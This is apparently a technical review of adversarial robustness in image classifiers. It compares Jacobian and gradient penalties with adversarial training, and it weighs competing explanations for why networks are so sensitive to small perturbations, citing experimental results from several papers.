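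On ImageNet, the penalty made a ResNet-18 more robust to both attacks but did not visibly improve its robustness to random noise. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network already coped well with noise. The result is still surprising, because the Frobenius norm determines the response to weak noise. Perhaps noise strong enough to change the predicted labels moves the image too far from the clean image for the Jacobian there to be informative.

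Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty can typically double the perturbation needed to fool a network, with little loss of clean accuracy. The Jacobian norms in the table fell by much more than half, so the margins probably shrank too. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case in networks that classify graph nodes, where penalizing the spectral norm of the combined weight matrix can merely scale down the logits without improving robustness.

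The classification loss penalizes small margins, but only weakly when the network is very confident. With two classes, halving the logits reduces a margin of 20 to 10 and halves the Jacobian, but adds less than 0.0001 to the cross-entropy loss. The success rate of attacks is therefore better evidence of robustness than a fall in the Jacobian norm.

### Norms and robust accuracy in a small network

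Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, derive the Frobenius penalty from the loss under attack:

1. To first order, a perturbation of l2 length ε raises the loss by at most ε times the length of the loss gradient.
2. The loss gradient is Jᵀ times the logit gradient, whose length is at most √2 for cross-entropy. The loss gradient is therefore at most √2 times as long as the spectral norm.
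3. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm.

The ordinary loss plus a suitable penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J is an approximate upper bound on the loss under attack. When the perturbation is bounded in the l-infinity norm, the sum of the absolute values of J's entries replaces the Frobenius norm.

They tested both penalties on a five-layer network trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits, using 20-step PGD. The norm in the table is the squared Frobenius norm for the l2 attack and the sum of absolute entries for the l-infinity attack. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

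| Attack limit | Penalty strength | Jacobian norm | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Correctly labelled images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.5 | 0 | 1,280 | 89.5% | 69.2% | 23% |
| l2, 0.5 | 0.01 | 10.3 | 93.3% | 86.7% | 7% |
| l2, 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 93.6% | 87.6% | 6% |
| l-infinity, 0.03 | 0 | 2,289 | 89.5% | 70.3% | 21% |
| l-infinity, 0.03 | 0.001 | 138.9 | 92.7% | 87.2% | 6% |
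| l-infinity, 0.03 | 0.005 | 76.7 | 92.8% | 88.7% | 4% |

Both penalties clearly reduce vulnerability, but by less than they reduce the norm. Under the l2 attack, the weaker penalty cuts the Frobenius norm by a factor of 11 and the share of images fooled by a factor of 3. The stronger penalty nearly halves the norm again but hardly changes the share of images fooled. The penalties also raise clean accuracy by three to four points, probably by reducing overfitting, and this may have enlarged the margins on test images.

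Wu and Li also prove a bound on how much higher the penalised loss can be on new images than on the training images. The bound shrinks with the Jacobian norm, but for this network it is in the thousands even at the smallest norm in the table, while a typical cross-entropy loss is around 1 or less. The bound therefore cannot explain the measured improvement. The gap between training and test accuracy under the l2 attack barely changed, at 12.6 points without the penalty and 13.3 and 11.3 with it.

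### Penalising the Jacobian or the weights

Roth and colleagues compared four ways of training their seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. They set each penalty's strength so that clean accuracy would roughly match that of adversarial training, then attacked the networks with ten-step PGD at a range of l2 limits.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Singular values at test images | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
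| Standard | 93.5% | Large | Low |
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | Much smaller | High |
| Spectral penalty on the Jacobian at the data | 84.6% | Much smaller | As high as with adversarial training |
| Spectral penalty on the weight matrices | 81.5% | Almost unchanged | Little better than standard |

The Jacobian penalty also matched adversarial training in a larger network (a wide ResNet) and on photographs of house numbers. The equivalence theorem predicts such a match under idealised conditions.

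The weight penalty is a useful control because it lowered clean accuracy by 12 points but added little robustness. Losing accuracy is therefore not enough to make a network robust. Robustness improved only in the two networks whose singular values fell.

However, the "Jacobian" penalty may depend on more than the Jacobian at the training image. Its published settings include an ε of 1.75, the same as the attack limit, which suggests that Roth and colleagues used the version that measures the change in the logits over a step of that length. Such a penalty is already close to adversarial training, so the match is less surprising. It also depends on the slopes along the whole step, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the derivative at the image.

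Roth and colleagues expected a Frobenius penalty to protect less well than a spectral one, because the largest singular value determines the largest possible response. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* compared several penalties on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the spectral penalty had no visible advantage. Accuracy under PGD was 20.2% without a penalty, 20.7% with the Frobenius penalty, 20.0% with the spectral one and 23.4% with a penalty on the length of the Jacobian's longest row. These results are weak evidence for any ranking, because the differences are small and the attack had only two steps.

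### Why a bound that holds everywhere can do little

The weight penalty is the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. The product of these norms bounds the norm of the Jacobian at every image, but this product can fall a lot while the network still computes exactly the same function.

For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs, where each input feeds one unit and each unit feeds one output. The first layer's weights are 10 and 1, and the second layer's are 1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100, although the network amplifies each input by a factor of at most 10. Changing all four weights to √10 leaves the network's function the same but reduces the product of the norms to 10 and the sum of their squares from 200 to 20.

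Even the tightest bound on the Jacobian over all inputs can be much larger than the Jacobian at the data. Suppose a network has one input, and its output is 0 for inputs up to 0.49, rises to 1 at 0.51 and stays there. If all the data lie near 0.1 and 0.9, the Jacobian at the data is zero, but any bound that holds for all inputs must be at least 50. A penalty on that bound would flatten the slope in the middle, where there are no data. Roth and colleagues argue that a global penalty acts mainly on such regions.

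They also checked where training had changed the network, by adding noise to an image and counting how many ReLUs kept their state. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both made the ReLUs more stable around test images, but had no effect around random points in the input space.

The networks also used batch normalisation, which may have further weakened the effect of the weight penalty. It rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread, which largely undoes any uniform shrinking of that layer's weights.

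### Does penalising a single gradient stop iterated attacks?

A penalty that takes less computation uses only the loss gradient at each clean image. Roth and colleagues argue that it cannot protect well against PGD, because it corresponds to a single backward pass in a logit direction set by the loss. Suppose the Jacobian has singular values 10 and 5, and the logit gradient lies along u₂. The penalty acts only on the response of 5, and would stay the same if the singular value of 10 rose to 100. An attack that later turns towards u₁ could exploit the larger response.

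Wu and Li point out another weakness, which is that the loss gradient can be small even if the logits respond strongly.

Roth and colleagues' argument is weaker for PGD with cross-entropy, because the steps of that attack can all follow the first gradient. When they do, a penalty on that gradient covers the direction the attack uses.

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimated the penalty from the difference in loss between two nearby images, which made training on ImageNet affordable, and reported robustness competitive with adversarial training. A later and stronger test comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They penalised the l1 norm of the loss gradient in Swin-B, a transformer for images, and attacked it on ImageNet with AutoAttack:

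| Training | Clean accuracy | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training, 3 PGD steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gradient penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the largest perturbation limit, with about 60% of the computation. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this robustness. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks changed the result by only 0.02 points. Adversarial images made on the adversarially trained network also fooled the penalized network less often than direct attacks did.

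The same penalty failed in a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, where clean accuracy fell to 17% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 7%. With GELUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs, these figures were 60% and 30%. Adversarial training worked with both, reaching 32% and 33% under attack, respectively. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the abrupt changes in a ReLU network's gradient, which make the penalty hard to minimise. Within a linear region, the penalty's derivative also doesn't reflect how steep the neighbouring regions are. A penalty on the change in the logits over a finite step does, which may be why the penalty of Roth and colleagues worked in ReLU networks.

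Roth and colleagues also apply their argument to single-step adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested such training with AutoAttack, using a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, plain sign steps gave 61.6% robust accuracy, close to the best single-step method. At 8/255, their robust accuracy was 0%, while clean accuracy was still 84.9%. Three modified single-step methods kept robust accuracy between 36% and 42%.

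Using only one gradient therefore cannot fully explain the collapse. A more likely reason is that the network becomes so curved that the gradient at the clean image no longer predicts what happens at the edge of the allowed region. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Swin-B, which at one point in single-step training classified 52% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 10% under 100-step PGD.

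*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions (2026)* penalises the response along several directions computed from the weights at each forward pass. Up to a relative l2 perturbation size of 0.012, the resulting networks were as robust as those trained with 40 PGD steps, and up to 0.02 they matched 3-step training. Multi-step training was better beyond those sizes. The gradient penalty's deficit on Swin-B also grows with perturbation size, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255.

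### Is the Jacobian the cause?

These experiments are good evidence that strong responses near the data contribute to vulnerability. Several penalties on those responses made attacks less successful, including strong attacks on a large network, while a penalty that barely changed the responses had little effect. But none of the penalties changes only the Jacobian at the clean image.

In Swin-B, the gradient penalty reduced the average l2 norm of the loss gradient from 28.7 to 0.31. It also reduced the average spectral norm of the loss's Hessian, which measures curvature, from about a million to 0.8. The lower curvature could matter as much as the smaller gradient, because a small gradient at the clean image offers little protection if it grows a short distance away. Both quantities depend on the network's confidence, so neither reduction comes purely from a change in the Jacobian.

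The adversarially trained network had the same average gradient norm at clean images as the network trained with the gradient penalty, 0.31, and almost the same curvature, yet it was 4.5 points more accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the l1 norm of each network's loss gradient while moving from the clean image towards a PGD image. The norm rose in both networks, but faster in the one trained with the gradient penalty. The difference in robustness therefore seems to come from how the networks behave away from the clean image.

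The direction of the gradients may matter as well as their length. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B so that the gradients of likely classes' logits lined up with the edges in the image, without penalising the gradients' length. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 35%. The improvement could come from the new directions or from shorter gradients that this training produced as a side effect.

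## Where the strongly amplified directions come from

Explaining a network's sensitivity by its large derivatives is nearly circular, because a derivative is a measure of sensitivity. The objection that explanations from the Jacobian only restate the problem is therefore partly fair. The Jacobian does yield testable predictions, such as which directions an attack favours and how much weaker the effect of random noise is, but it does not explain why a trained network has such large derivatives.

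Some sensitivity is unavoidable, because a classifier has to give different outputs for cats and dogs. When *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) penalized the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, only a strong penalty drove the Jacobians to zero, and the classifier then performed much worse.

But real networks are far steeper than their task requires. The adversarial images that Roth and colleagues tested with noise lay far closer to their originals than to any other image, so the attack could not have reached a boundary halfway to the nearest other image. Answering the objection requires explaining this extra steepness.

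### Large gradients before any training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the excess to a network's random initial weights. Programmers usually give these weights a variance inversely proportional to each unit's number of inputs, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. In a unit connected to d pixel values, each weight is about 1/√d in size. The l2 norm of the unit's gradient is about 1 for any d, but its l1 norm is about d × 1/√d, or √d. A sign step of size ε therefore changes the output by about ε√d, while the output does not grow with d.

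This corrects the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, who held the size of the weights fixed and so predicted growth in proportion to d. Tanay and Griffin's objection also does not apply here, because random weights are unrelated to the image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same result for deep ReLU networks, under these assumptions:

- Each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights.
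- The units form layers, and no path from a pixel to a logit crosses a layer twice.
- The weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.

The l2 norm of each logit's gradient then does not depend on d. If every pixel also has statistically similar connections to the output, the l1 norm grows as √d. This condition holds for fully connected networks and nearly holds for convolutional ones.

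Tracing the squared gradient back from a logit shows why the architecture doesn't matter. A unit with n inputs passes the squared gradient back to each input, multiplied by the squared weight, which is 2/n on average. The ReLU halves this on average, so the n contributions add up to the original amount. The total that reaches the pixels is therefore the same for any number of layers and any width.

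The assumptions about the weights fail once training begins, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. The average l1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to fool, but their accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it.

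Tanay and Griffin found that enlarged digits were no easier to attack. The classifiers probably account for the difference. When CIFAR-10 images are enlarged to 256×256 by copying pixels, the copies always have equal values, so 98% of the directions in the input space never occur in the data. A regularised linear classifier can have almost no weight along those directions, whereas a network with random initial weights starts out sensitive to all of them.

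In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) avoided copied pixels by shrinking high-resolution photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks to recognise vegetable seeds, dishes of food, or the AI generator that had made an image. Attacks consistently needed smaller changes per pixel at higher resolutions, even against networks with defences.

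Results from one of their classifiers suggest that initial weights are not the only reason. It uses a frozen CLIP encoder that receives every image at 224×224, so its weights and number of inputs are the same at every resolution. Yet the root-mean-square change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed images fell from 0.34 steps on the 255-step scale at the lowest resolution to 0.11 at the highest. Perhaps larger images let the attacker add finer patterns.

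Another explanation based on dimension concerns how the data is distributed. If each class were spread widely enough over the space of images, nearly every image would lie close to a boundary of any classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether classes are spread this widely by estimating the volume of a box around each one. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn) for n pixel values, and on the seed images λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96. With classes this concentrated, the theory does not guarantee that images lie near a boundary. They leave open whether λ rises with resolution because of the data or the networks.

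### Random networks and small perturbations

A large gradient changes the label only if the margin is small enough. For a linear function with random weights w, the gradient is w and the margin is |w·x|. The image x is effectively a random direction relative to w, so the margin is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Dividing by the gradient's norm ‖w‖ gives a distance to the boundary of about ‖x‖/√d, which is 1.8% of ‖x‖ for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3072).

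Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that random ReLU networks behave in nearly the same way. Their networks have a fixed number of layers, Gaussian weights and a single output whose sign is the label. For any given image, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sign can be flipped by a step along the gradient whose length relative to the image is at most a constant times √(log(1/δ)/d). The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. The result requires that no layer be too narrow compared with the widest.

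They first show that the gradient is long and the output small, and then that the gradient hardly changes within a ball that contains the boundary. Few ReLUs switch inside this ball because few have inputs close enough to zero. The argument fails for very deep networks. If the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network is almost constant, so no small step can flip its label.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves a similar result for convolutional networks. With high probability:

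1. The output at the image is at most some constant a.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which makes it negative. A more careful version of the proof covers a single gradient step and requires a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, a fixed number of layers, and a number of channels that does not grow much from layer to layer.

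The second step needs a lower bound on the Jacobian. The proof takes a random vector r whose entries are +1 or −1 and shows that each layer preserves enough of its length. The average of ‖Jr‖² equals the squared Frobenius norm of J, so this norm must be large. The final layer uses a random weight vector u to combine the N features into one output. The gradient of that output is Jᵀu, whose average squared length is the squared Frobenius norm divided by N.

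The proof also shows that if a random convolution has sufficiently more input channels than output channels, all its singular values lie between two positive constants. Such a layer does not amplify a few directions far more than the rest. Random weights can therefore explain why a gradient is large compared with the margin, but they probably don't explain the few dominant singular vectors that Roth and colleagues found after training.

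### What training leaves in place

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) argues that results on random weights do not by themselves explain trained networks, and proves a result that connects the random and trained cases.

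Training changes the weights of a first-layer unit by adding multiples of the training images. If all the images lie in a linear subspace, the weight updates do too. The component of each unit's weights orthogonal to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value, and the network stays sensitive to image perturbations in those orthogonal directions.

Suppose ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace, and an image activates k of the m hidden units. With high probability, the part of the gradient outside the subspace has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)). If half the units are active and 90% of the dimensions lie outside, this bound is 0.47.

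The margin cannot grow without limit to compensate, because the training loss flattens out as the margin increases. Melamed and colleagues estimate that the smallest training margin stops growing at around (log d)², while an image's length is about √d. This comparison is meant for very large d and guarantees little for CIFAR-10, where (log d)² is about 64 and √d is about 55.

They also prove that one direction outside the subspace can flip the label of every image, though the required distance depends on the image. The theorem requires many more dimensions outside the subspace than hidden units. It may help explain Khrulkov and Oseledets's observation that a single perturbation can fool a network on many images.

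The explanation implies that smaller initial weights should help, as should weight decay, which shrinks the leftover weights at every step. In an experiment on digits confined to a 32-dimensional subspace, smaller initial first-layer weights moved the boundary further away for unrestricted attacks and for attacks outside the subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks inside it.

Real images do not lie exactly in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal components account for 95% of the variance, but the images still vary a little along the rest. Training can therefore change the weights along those remaining components, though probably slowly. The theorems also cover only two-layer networks whose second layer stays fixed.

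### Directions that carry the classes

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that a network is vulnerable along certain directions because it uses those same directions to classify.

The directions for a class were found by moving images of other classes to the boundary with DeepFool and computing the second derivatives of the difference between the two class scores there. These matrices of second derivatives were averaged over the images, and the directions are the eigenvectors of the average. The boundary was nearly flat along most of them, and moving an image in those directions had little effect. Along the few directions where the boundary curved strongly, the class score changed in a similar way for almost every image. For example, adding faint diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made a CIFAR-10 network label it "frog".

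Jetley and colleagues then projected every image onto a limited number of directions and classified what remained. In many cases, a fairly small number of the most curved directions preserved most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat directions preserved very little. Adversarial perturbations also lay mostly along the curved directions. Singular vectors of a stack of DeepFool perturbations gave the same pattern, so the second derivatives were not essential.

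They also tested what it costs to remove directions. They shrank ImageNet photographs and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet, which discards the finest detail. The attacks were made for the original network and then lengthened by a fixed factor:

| Reduced size | Clean accuracy | Labels changed, original length | Labels changed, 5 times | Labels changed, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
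| 227 (no reduction) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 33% | 94% | 98% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 36% | 89% | 96% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 42% | 75% | 88% |

Reducing the images to 100 pixels per side lowers accuracy by almost ten points. It seems to stop most of the attacks, but perturbations ten times as long, still only about 1.5% of the image's length, change 88% of the labels. An attack designed for the reduced images works as well as before. At the original length, more labels change as the images get smaller, perhaps because shrinking itself changes some of them.

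Some overlap between useful and vulnerable directions is unavoidable. A linear two-class classifier uses only the image's position along its weight vector, so an attack must change that position. The more informative findings are that the directions are few, many images share them, and they work on test images.

The experiments also removed directions from networks after training. If a network can learn to use its inputs differently, this overstates how much accuracy it must lose to become robust. For example, adversarial training made Swin-B far harder to fool with a moderate loss of clean accuracy. Jetley and colleagues attribute the problem to how the network responds to the features, not to the features alone.

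### Interference between features

A network may also respond to the wrong inputs because it represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this arrangement, called superposition, in small networks. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of stripes, which the network represents as a direction in a hidden layer. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, so if it stores 100 features, some must overlap. The overlaps cause only small errors as long as few features are active at once.

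An attacker can make the errors add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.05. Changing only the target raises its reading by 0.05, while changing the other 100 features raises it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

*Toy Models of Superposition* found that adversarial vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but made no firm claim about real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions and confirmed the trend, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Their evidence for real networks is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the features in a layer, reconstructed the layers of adversarially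 trained ResNet-18s more accurately, which would be expected if those layers had less superposition.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) uses a task in which we can calculate the correct label after any attack. Each of k classes has its own inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs to m numbers and then computes k logits from them. Its Jacobian is the product of the two weight matrices, so the Jacobian's rank is at most m. Ideally, each logit would respond only to its own class's inputs, but that requires rank k. When m is less than k, some logits must also respond to other classes' inputs.

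The cosine similarity between the PGD perturbations and the best perturbation predicted by theory averaged 0.97 with m = 2 and k = 6, and 0.92 with m = 30 and k = 90. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the best perturbation in a linear network is the gradient of the margin between two classes, and PGD closely follows that gradient whatever the weights are.

Other results are more persuasive. When m equalled k, 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed the network's label without also changing the correct one. With m fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as k increased. How features overlapped also determined whether attacks transferred between networks. With uncorrelated inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical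 and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer of m dimensions before the logits. For each successful attack, they predicted its effect on the other classes from the overlaps between the class vectors in the last weight matrix. The table gives the correlations between these predictions and the effects calculated from the pixel gradients.

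| Data set | m = 0.2k | m = 0.3k | m = 0.5k | m = k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. Strengthening it reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation on CIFAR-10 from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations describe how an attack's effects are spread across the classes, not how easily it succeeds. If an attack moves the narrow layer's output from one class vector towards another, the last weight matrix changes the other logits according to how much their class vectors overlap with those two. Vulnerability also depends on how far a small change in the pixels moves that output.

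Overlap between class vectors cannot be the general cause either, because the last layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has far more dimensions than there are classes, and these networks are still easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Features in earlier layers may overlap too, but nobody has a complete list of them to check.

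### A decision boundary close to the images

Natural images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface and then bends it slightly around the training images, so that each one is on the correct side. In this model, the gradients become large and point away from the surface.

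For example, let z be an image's height above the surface, and let the network's output be az + g, where g is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The boundary lies at z = −g/a, so if a is 10, the boundary is 0.1 below each cat and 0.1 above each dog. A larger a makes the dimples shallower, so a smaller perturbation is enough to cross the boundary.

But natural images have z = 0, so the network classifies them equally well for any a, including zero. The model therefore needs a separate explanation for why a becomes large during training. Shamir and colleagues suggest that shallow dimples are easier to learn, since the boundary can separate neighbouring cats and dogs without bending sharply. This is plausible, but they do not prove it.

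Artificial images generated from 128 numbers form a surface in the space of all possible images. When the model was tested on images from two nonlinear generators, the adversarial step was 33 and 18 times as long as its component along this surface, compared with 4.9 times for a random direction. With a linear generator, the ratio was 1.0001, so the step stayed almost entirely within the surface.

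The linear result is hard to reconcile with the later theorem by Melamed and colleagues that the gradient's component outside a linear subspace stays large. Both can hold if the component inside the subspace was about 70 times as long as the component outside, or if the initial weights were unusually small.

For real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They compared unrestricted PGD attacks with attacks restricted to moving along the surface and attacks restricted to moving away from it.

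| Data set | Random direction: total length / length along the surface | PGD perturbation: total length / length along the surface | Surface-only attack, relative to unrestricted | Off-surface attack, relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

Restricting attacks to the surface makes them about four to six times as long, while restricting them to directions away from it barely lengthens them. Shamir and colleagues take this as strong support for their model. However, the PGD perturbations for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are about as far from the surface as random directions are, and those for the digits are closer to it.

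A linear function whose gradient has these components would give nearly the same attack lengths. Its surface-only attack would be longer than its unrestricted attack by exactly the ratio in the third column, and its off-surface attack would be 2% to 4% longer. The measurements therefore show that the gradient does not favour the surface, which occupies only a small share of the dimensions. Leftover random weights would give a similar result, so the measurements do not show that training turned the gradient away from the surface.

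Shamir and colleagues also measured the distance from 100 CIFAR-10 images to the boundary during training. The distance fell in the first epochs and then stayed roughly constant, as the model predicts for the two phases.

### Telling the explanations apart

More than one explanation can be true of the same network. Leftover weights could make it sensitive to fine patterns that images never contain, while overlapping features could make it confuse patterns that images do contain. Even the dimpled manifold model and the findings of Jetley and colleagues can both be correct. Because the surface is curved, a direction that points away from it at one image can run along it at another, where it can help distinguish classes.

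But the explanations do imply different things about the Jacobian:

| Explanation | Off-surface part of the gradient during training | Effect of weight decay | Natural images along the top singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover initial weights | Stays near its initial size | Shrinks this part | Vary little |
| Directions that carry the classes | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Vary, and differ between classes |
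| Superposition | No clear prediction | Can increase interference | Contain the separate features, but rarely in the attack's combination |
| Dimpled manifold | Grows | No clear prediction | Vary little near each image |

Adversarial training is a poor way to choose between these explanations, because they can all explain why it helps. Weight decay is more useful, because it should reduce the responses left over from initialisation but may increase overlap between features. It may also shrink the margins, so a test has to divide the gradient of each margin by the margin itself.

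An experimenter could train copies of one network with different initial weight sizes and amounts of weight decay, saving each copy at regular intervals. For each saved version, they would split the margin's gradient at test images into a part along the image surface and a part away from it. If the off-surface part keeps its initial length, and that length scales with the initial weights, this would support the explanation from leftover weights. If it grows regardless of its initial length, this would favour the dimpled manifold model.

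The experimenter should also find the directions that the network amplifies most across many images, by stacking the images' Jacobians as Khrulkov and Oseledets did. Projecting unmodified test images onto these directions would show how much natural images vary along them and how well an image's position along them predicts its class. Strong differences between classes would support Jetley and colleagues.

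*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* identified seven directions per input from the weights and the units active at that input. Removing them from a perturbation eliminated about two thirds of its adversarial effect, while removing seven random directions out of 784 eliminated almost none. This is good evidence that a few directions account for much of the attack's effect, but directions computed separately for each image do not settle where they come from. Removing such directions from the clean image would not settle it either. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the logits equal J(x)x, so removing the image's components along the Jacobian's singular vectors reduces the linear prediction of the logits to zero, wherever those vectors came from.

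Superposition is the hardest explanation to test in an ordinary network, because the relevant features may lie in hidden layers where their directions are unknown. Narrowing a layer makes more features share each dimension, but it can also lower accuracy. In the transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, narrowing the layer from ten dimensions to two lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 59%. Their ResNet-50s kept more of their accuracy, so they would be better for measuring whether pixel gradients grow relative to the margins as the layer narrows.
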